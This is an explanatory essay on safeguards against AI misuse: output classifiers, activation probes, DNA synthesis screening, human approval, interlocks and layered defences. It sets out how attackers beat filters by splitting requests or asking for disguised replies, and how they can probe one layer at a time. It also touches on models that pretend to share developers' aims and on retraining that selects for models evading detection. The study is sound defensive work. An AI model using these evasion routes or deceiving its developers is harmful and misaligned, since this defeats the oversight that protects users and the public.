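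## Checks on the model's output

Designers can restrict a payment tool to accepting only an invoice number, but a chatbot would be useless if its answers were restricted that tightly. When a model writes for a human reader, the operator's last chance to intervene is to check the text before the reader receives it. An output filter is a program, usually another language model, that does this check.

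### How a filter turns text into a decision

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An input classifier read the user's prompt, and an output classifier read only the model's reply. Both learned from examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemistry list, for example, permitted explanations of household chemicals and forbade help with purifying restricted ones.

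The output classifier works while the model is still writing:

1. After each token, it calculates a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful.
2. The system compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the user sees the token and the model continues.
4. If the score is above it, the system stops the reply. The user keeps whatever has already appeared.

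A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also interrupts more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals in ordinary conversations under a fixed limit. The right balance depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as the minimum-error formula implies.

A classifier's correct score helps only if the system acts on it in time. During one test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

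### What the early filters missed

Anthropic offered outsiders rewards of up to $15,000 to attack a prototype. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. No single attack produced answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

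A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In testing, it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and used 23.7% more computation. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure how well the filter would work against people who adapt to it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers broke up a request so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the model to reply in disguised language, which the output classifier couldn't interpret because it never received the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another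 cut it only to 49%.

Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This gave the filter the missing context but took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic then screened all traffic with a lighter classifier, so that the exchange classifier had to examine only the suspicious exchanges.

### Monitors that read activations

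A monitor can also use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates as it processes each token. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

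Training the probe is harder than running it. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin just like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half for the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the places with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't stop a reply.

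The probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The decision on that traffic depends on both scores. The table compares four generations of the system. An attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

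| System | Serious attacks found | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap and expensive classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

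The fall in overhead is large and clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. If the first and last systems were equally robust and every attempt had the same chance of success, the last would still do at least this well about one time in seven. The counts also depend on who is attacking. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although the paid testers had found none.

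A probe reads the model's internal activations, so a customer who only receives text can't run one. It is also less independent than a separate classifier, because the model being guarded produces those activations. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe against human attackers, but not against a model trying to conceal something. Activations may show how the model has interpreted a request, but they can't show facts about the user that the model never received.

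### The weaker model behind Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that it considered too dangerous to offer the public without classifiers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Selected organisations received Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Everyone else received Fable 5, with classifiers that checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). Those requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice.

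A false alarm does less damage when the user still gets an answer, so a cautious threshold is easier to accept. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests, and reported that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The safeguards affected some users much more than that average suggests. At launch they blocked almost all biology. Even the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also disrupted independent testing, lowering Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%,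 although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

The safeguards also failed to stop some requests. Before launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models under a US government directive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* traces the directive to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code that exploited one. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to models of this class. When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, a retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.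 That figure covers one attack the developers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the current version as one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for the version with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic, Fable has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities since version 5.1, but with a wide margin of caution around riskier requests.

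### One text, several effects

Better classifiers can't settle every case, because the same text can be used for good or harm. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers need much the same help as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is "context: who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A user can answer that question in the prompt, but may be lying.

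Biology has the same difficulty. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send the same request, Lin and Wonham's observability condition implies that a filter with no other information has to treat them alike.

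Anthropic's verification programmes add information from outside the text. The company checks an organisation before giving it a model with fewer restrictions, but an employee of a verified organisation can still misuse the model.

Harmless outputs can also become harmful when someone combines them. Some of the people who attacked Sharma and colleagues' prototype split forbidden tasks into innocent-looking parts. A fraudster could ask for an invoice template one day and a polite reminder about late payment the next, neither of which is fraudulent, and then add a false account number by hand.

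Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This helps when the pieces of an attack pass through one company's records, but not if the attacker gets them from several companies' models, or from a library, and combines them on a private computer.

### Judging the answer instead of the intent

OpenAI has tried to rely less on guesses about the user. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to the intent a prompt seemed to show. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, although the details would have been equally useful to a bomber.

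Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model according to its answer. A grader gives the answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an example with invented scores, a full answer to a risky question is perfectly helpful but clearly unsafe, so its reward (helpfulness × safety) is 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safer course gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours it.

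Under the policy behind the safety score, an answer is unsafe if it would make it materially easier to cause harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but step-by-step guidance is not. Explicit intent also counts, so a user who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a refusal even to a general question.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. GPT-5 is also better in many other respects, so these figures overstate the effect of the training method alone. In a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training, safety improved on the unclear prompts and stayed about the same on the others.

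GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, a language model graded 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as having moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a separate trial covering illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

The method changes the model instead of adding a separate check, so an attack that defeats the model's training can also defeat this protection. The grader also scores one answer at a time, so the problem of combined pieces remains. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to moving away from refusals. It keeps the existing line between answering and refusing, and tries to make the refusals more constructive.

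### A theorem about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models cannot be reliably filtered by anything weaker than themselves. Its main theorem concerns filters on prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent source. The filter's designers may query the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it cannot simply block everything.

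The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing, even with many processors working in parallel. If these puzzles exist, the model can do some calculations that a filter that runs for less time can't. The proof uses puzzles based on repeatedly squaring a number, which a large quantum computer could break. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles on Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy equations that may be hard even for quantum computers.

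The 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not refute this assumption, because they still need more than polynomial time and the filters in the theorem are limited to polynomial time.

The theorem establishes that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues accept that theirs may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that any model in use is like this, or how often a filter would fail against ordinary attackers. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, classifiers built from a small model stopped nearly all attacks on much larger models. The theorem also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model or monitors that read its activations, though these could still fail.

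A second theorem covers output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This result depends heavily on the standard of harm, and Ball and colleagues choose one that neither the model nor the filter can calculate. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is a precise version of the claim that harm may not be visible in the text, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

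Ball and colleagues argue that judgement has to be part of the intelligent system and can't be added from outside. This claim is stronger than what they prove. A filter that fails on a specially constructed model may still be worth having on the models that companies sell.

### When the text is close to the effect

A filter needs much less context to judge some outputs. When a coding agent writes a command that runs immediately, the filter can examine almost exactly what the computer will execute, and the command takes effect without a person having to read it and act on it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. But a command's effect still depends on the computer it runs on. Deleting every file in a folder may tidy up a test computer or destroy a company's accounts, and the agent runtime can find out which computer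 it is more easily than a text filter can.

Other text is dangerous in nearly anyone's hands. Anthropic aims to block all requests for help with ransomware, self-spreading malware, or sabotage of power and water systems, because such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. Very few people have a legitimate use for detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, so a filter can refuse everyone who requests them without identifying the user.

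Making such a weapon also takes many steps, and a filter doesn't have to block every one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten only 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%, of the time. Real attackers can try again, although a novice may not be able to tell which answers are incomplete. With the same 60% chance, a fraudster who needs only one convincing invoice would succeed at the first attempt 60% of the time.

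## Checks where the effect takes place

Many harmful outputs have to get past a person, an institution or a machine before they have any effect, and a check at that point can use information that never reaches the model. For example, a convincing fake invoice costs a company nothing until somebody pays it. The accounts department can look for a matching order and delivery, and refuse to pay if either is missing, without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote the invoice.

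### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for checks where the effect takes place in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, and an attacker can leave that use out of the prompt. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The model writing the message can't see the file, so it could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails.

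An email scanner can examine a message's attachments and compare its links with a list of known malicious sites. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put the main defences against misuse in the places attackers target. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. When they developed the argument in 2025, they also accepted that training a model to refuse can hinder casual attackers.

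In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either.

The evidence on phishing mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes a Reuters test in which six leading chatbots all produced usable scam material once the testers gave a simple pretext, such as research. Better training might prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who asks for an ordinary office email. The company hosting the model has one advantage over the scanner, however, since it can review hundreds of past requests from one account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

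Biological weapons are a harder case for them. In 2024 they argued that the information was already on the internet and that the difficult steps were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. They also argued that a safe model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, since most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology. But Anthropic later narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards, which suggests that a model can workably refuse some of these questions without refusing all of them. Refusing some harmless questions is also easier to justify when answering a harmful one could contribute to an epidemic than when it could produce a scam email.

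O'Keefe's modest claim therefore holds up. The better argument for checks at the destination is that they work whichever model the attacker used. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers to biological attacks, but they point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are only months behind the best closed ones. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order from anyone, including attackers using downloaded models, which an AI company's filter does not affect.

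### Matching payments against a ledger

Accountants have long checked payments by reconciliation, comparing the bank's record with the company's own. If the agent pays the paper supplier twice, the clerk finds the duplicate even if both payments appear as successful in the agent's log. The clerk also finds payments that the company didn't owe.

Like a payment proof that starts from the ledger, reconciliation misses a false debt. It also usually happens after the money has left. Some banks offer a service called positive pay, which compares cheques before they are paid. The company sends the bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank holds any that don't match. This stops forged cheques, but not a genuine cheque for an invented debt.

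### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that build it to order from a sequence of genetic letters. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call this step a key choke point in AI-assisted protein engineering because it turns a digital design into a physical substance. Suppliers can screen an order by comparing its sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and they can check who the customer is.

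AI complicates the comparison because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well screening software detects such variants. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After its developers updated the software, it missed about 3% of them.

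The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have functioned as toxins. The designs were also variants of known dangerous proteins. In a comment from the Science Media Centre, an expert identifies entirely new harmful proteins as the greater challenge. The supplier is close to the effect, but it still has to infer from a sequence what a protein would do in a human body.

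A mark added at the design stage could help suppliers recognize AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that hides such a mark in the proteins without degrading their function. Suppliers that look for the mark would still miss designs from tools that don't add it.

The United States has moved from voluntary screening to a partial requirement. Its government first published guidance in 2010 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out the main terms. Suppliers must verify their customers and use software that a federal standards agency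 has tested to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions.

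Privately funded laboratories fall outside the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticism from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a way around screening. Gigi Gronvall notes that the rules for machines cover only new ones, and that scientists can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Kapoor and Narayanan object to controls on AI models because such controls depend on a single choke point, and Gronvall's last criticism shows that synthesis screening partly shares this weakness.

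The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Cotton and Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department regulate synthesis security. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

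### Approval by a person

Agent designers often have a person approve an action just before it takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of the prompts according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

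A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The results of a direct test are more worrying. The developer site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 prompts. A classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall during the session.

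In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through. Still, the gap is large enough that routine approval by users looks like a poor main defence.

People did better when the question drew on something they knew. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that users read plans and compare them with what they wanted. For the invoice agent, a warehouse clerk who has to confirm that the paper arrived adds a fact the runtime lacks, while a manager who clicks through 200 payment requests probably adds very little.

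According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), review is effective only if errors are detectable, the reviewer can recognise them, and the available interventions work. The organisation must also explicitly assign the job, train people for it and give them time. Otherwise it may create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so. The paper offers a framework and doesn't measure how much each condition contributes.

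Gaube and colleagues also distinguish reviewing single outputs from reviewing the system over days or weeks. The accounts department is well placed to do the second kind of review, since it might notice that one supplier's invoices have doubled since the agent took over, even if each invoice looked reasonable.

### The Therac-25

An interlock is a device that physically prevents an action unless a measured condition holds. For example, a microwave oven has switches that cut the power when its door is open, regardless of who opened it or why.

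The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, became the standard example of what can happen when designers give up interlocks and rely on software. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread out the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, the patient would get a massive overdose.

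An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. The manufacturer, AECL, left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive radiation overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died from their injuries.

In the first of two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator quickly corrected a mistake in the treatment settings. The software registered only part of the change, so the beam and the turntable were set for different treatments. The screen showed an obscure error message and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The machine often produced minor faults, and operators routinely pressed a key to continue. The operator did so this time, and the patient received a second overdose.

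The Therac-20's software had the same programming error that was deadly on the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the error only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, because the protective circuits kept the beam from coming on. AECL's later corrections to the Therac-25 included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam and a separate sensor for the turntable's position.

The interlock on the older machine enforced a narrow rule about the beam and the equipment in its path, and breaking that rule could kill. It did not establish that a treatment was correct, since a doctor could still prescribe the wrong dose or a nurse could bring in the wrong patient.

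### Runtime assurance for robots

The same problem arises in robots controlled by AI instead of ordinary software. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that a text filter doesn't check whether a movement is physically safe. "Bring that box here quickly" contains no harmful language, but a robot that obeys it may run into someone.

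Their survey recommends runtime assurance, which checks a robot's commands against physical limits while it is operating and blocks unsafe ones. In a common design, a learned controller normally drives the robot, and a much simpler controller takes over when the robot approaches the edge of the region that engineers have shown to be safe. For a robot on wheels, the central calculation may be its stopping distance:

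stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the rate of braking. Suppose a warehouse robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and 2.55 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. If someone is standing 2 metres ahead, the monitor can allow the lower speed and block the higher one without any information about the robot's task.

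The calculation assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop from the lower speed, so the monitor would have to slow the robot further. Engineers therefore have to decide which human movements to allow for. They also have to trust the sensors that detect obstacles, and Feng and colleagues warn that attackers can interfere with them.

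Safety standards already set numerical physical limits of the kind Young proposed. For example, ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work beside people, lists limits on the force, pressure and energy that a robot may apply to the human body.

### Depth in the stack and distance from the effect

Interlocks are at the bottom of the stack, where checks usually have the least information about harm. They work because they are close to the effect, meaning that little else has to happen, in other machines or in people's decisions, between the event they observe and the harm.

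| | Far from the effect | Close to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low in the stack | A chip that slows a language model's calculations | A circuit that keeps a radiation beam off unless the target is in place |
| High in the stack | A filter that reads the text of an invoice | A payment service that compares the invoice with delivery records |

When an agent acts by sending messages, a higher layer usually has more of the information needed to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. But a robot's motors and sensors connect to the bottom layer, so the hardware there can measure the robot's actual speed, while the model's text only describes what the robot is supposed to do. A check that uses those measurements can be hard for the model to tamper with and still have good information about a collision. This largely removes the trade-off between resisting tampering and recognizing harm, but only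 for harms that depend on something a device can measure or control.

A benchtop DNA synthesizer controls the effect directly, since no DNA comes out if the machine rejects the job. But no sensor in the machine can measure whether a sequence is dangerous, so it depends on the screener to judge that. It also sits in the laboratory of the person whose job it may need to reject, and that person has more opportunity than a language model to tamper with it.

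### Destinations without a working check

A check where the effect takes place protects only the systems that have one. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that lack adequate defences against cyberattacks. They attribute governments' poor record partly to the number of separate bodies that would have to act and find money. Every hospital has to repair its own computers, whereas an AI company can add one filter for all its users. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that downstream defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society while AI developers collect the profits.

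Sometimes inspectors are in place but can't identify what they are inspecting. Atanda (2026) explains in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

Other effects take place where no one is in a position to check for them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who asks a model for accurate summaries of news stories and then adds misleading context. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A social media company could check public posts, but a private conversation between friends has no intermediary to check it.

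A gatekeeper also has to act before irreversible harm occurs. A DNA supplier can refuse an order, but a hospital may not detect an engineered virus until a patient has already infected other people. Detection at that stage can only limit the damage, which is one reason Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation as well as screening.

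## What stacking several layers adds

Every check has gaps. For example, a DNA supplier can miss a redesigned toxin, and an output filter can miss a disguised request. AI developers therefore usually plan to use several checks, which engineers call defence in depth. Safety researchers often picture each check as a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes line up, so the value of the stack depends on how often that happens.

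### The case for several layers

Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers examine a model during training with about half a dozen methods, such as studying its internal representations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a method gave a warning, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. The plan calls for "largely-independent lines of defense". It assumes that no single method is reliable, but that a model of roughly human ability couldn't evade them all.

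Some hardware designers also present their mechanisms as one layer among several. Ma and Forzani point out that each layer rests on its own assumption. Alignment training depends on the model complying, and permissions depend on people overseeing what the model does with them. Gomes matches five threats from downloadable models to hardware, software, institutional and legal measures, and finds that no one type covers every threat. For example, the list has no software measure against the evasion of export sanctions.

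Gomes's argument is about coverage, since different layers deal with different threats. Anthropic's plan also needs redundancy, where several layers guard against the same threat so that one can catch what another misses. This works well only if the layers tend to miss different things.

### Misses that coincide

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1%, of harmful actions get through all three.

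Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, which defeats every layer at once. This cause affects 5% of harmful actions. Among the other 95%, each layer misses about 5.3%, which brings its total to 10%. The share that gets through *n* layers is:

c + (1 − c)q<sup>n</sup>

Here *c* is the share that the common cause affects (0.05), and *q* is each layer's miss rate for the rest (0.053).

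| Layers | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Three, with independent misses | 0.1% |
| Three, with half of each layer's misses shared | 5.01% |
| Ten, with half of each layer's misses shared | 5.00% |
| Three, with half of each layer's misses shared, plus an unrelated layer that misses 50% | 2.5% |

Going from three layers to ten barely reduces losses, while adding one mediocre layer with unrelated weaknesses halves them. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others.

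False alarms accumulate too. If each of three layers independently blocks 2% of good payments, together they block 5.9%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several programmers write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers had assumed that these programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

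The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

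About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that one reason for the shared faults is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment.

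The programs were short and all solved the same problem, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other software. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless.

The assumption that layers fail independently is especially hard to test in very reliable systems. If ten independent layers each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases, so testers would need about 10 billion trials to expect a single joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at such levels of reliability, so designers need some other reason to believe that their layers fail in different circumstances.

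The question has become more pressing because AI has made additional versions easier to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many programs from one specification. If the same model writes them all, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. An agent and a monitor built on the same model may also share mistakes.

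Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of training AI systems to be safe. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a method, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Three of the methods require few resources to use with current models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions.

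They found a more promising pair in debate, where two models argue before a judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations. For every condition except dangerous generalization from training, they rated at least one of the two as resistant. They rated that remaining condition as a threat to six of the seven methods.

These ratings are judgements, not experimental results, and the paper's table is inconsistent with its text on whether one method resists deception. Dung and Mai's seven methods all shape the model itself, so it is unsurprising that they share weaknesses. The paper leaves out monitors and other external controls, such as a bank's fraud department, which can still refuse a payment when the model's training has failed.

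### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Knight and Leveson chose inputs at random, so inputs that made eight programs fail came up only twice in a million. An attacker who found one of those inputs could use it every time. Whether failures are independent therefore depends on the mix of inputs, which an attacker can change.

If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through. Someone who makes 1,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and may then be able to repeat it. If the system reveals which layer blocked each attempt, the attacker may be able to work on one layer at a time. Beating each layer takes ten attempts on average, so beating all three could take about 30 attempts instead of 1,000, as long as changes that defeat one layer don't make the attack fail at another. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt and limiting the number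 of attempts both make this search harder.

Layers can fail on the same attacks even when they share no defect, because some attackers are more skilled than others. If one attacker in ten can beat every layer and the rest can beat none, each layer misses 10% of attacks, and so does the whole stack. Testing each layer separately would give the same 10% if the layers failed independently, so testers have to attack the complete system.

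Anthropic plans such tests for its bumpers. Researchers who know every bumper would try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If the researchers fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because they can try just a few of the many possible misaligned models.

Developers can also weaken their own tests, even without an attacker. Each time they retrain a model because it set off a bumper, they favour models that don't set off the bumpers, whether or not those models are safe. According to Anthropic's plan, a full set of excellent bumpers might withstand thousands of rounds of retraining, but a set of only two or three could fail after a few.

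### When another layer makes things worse

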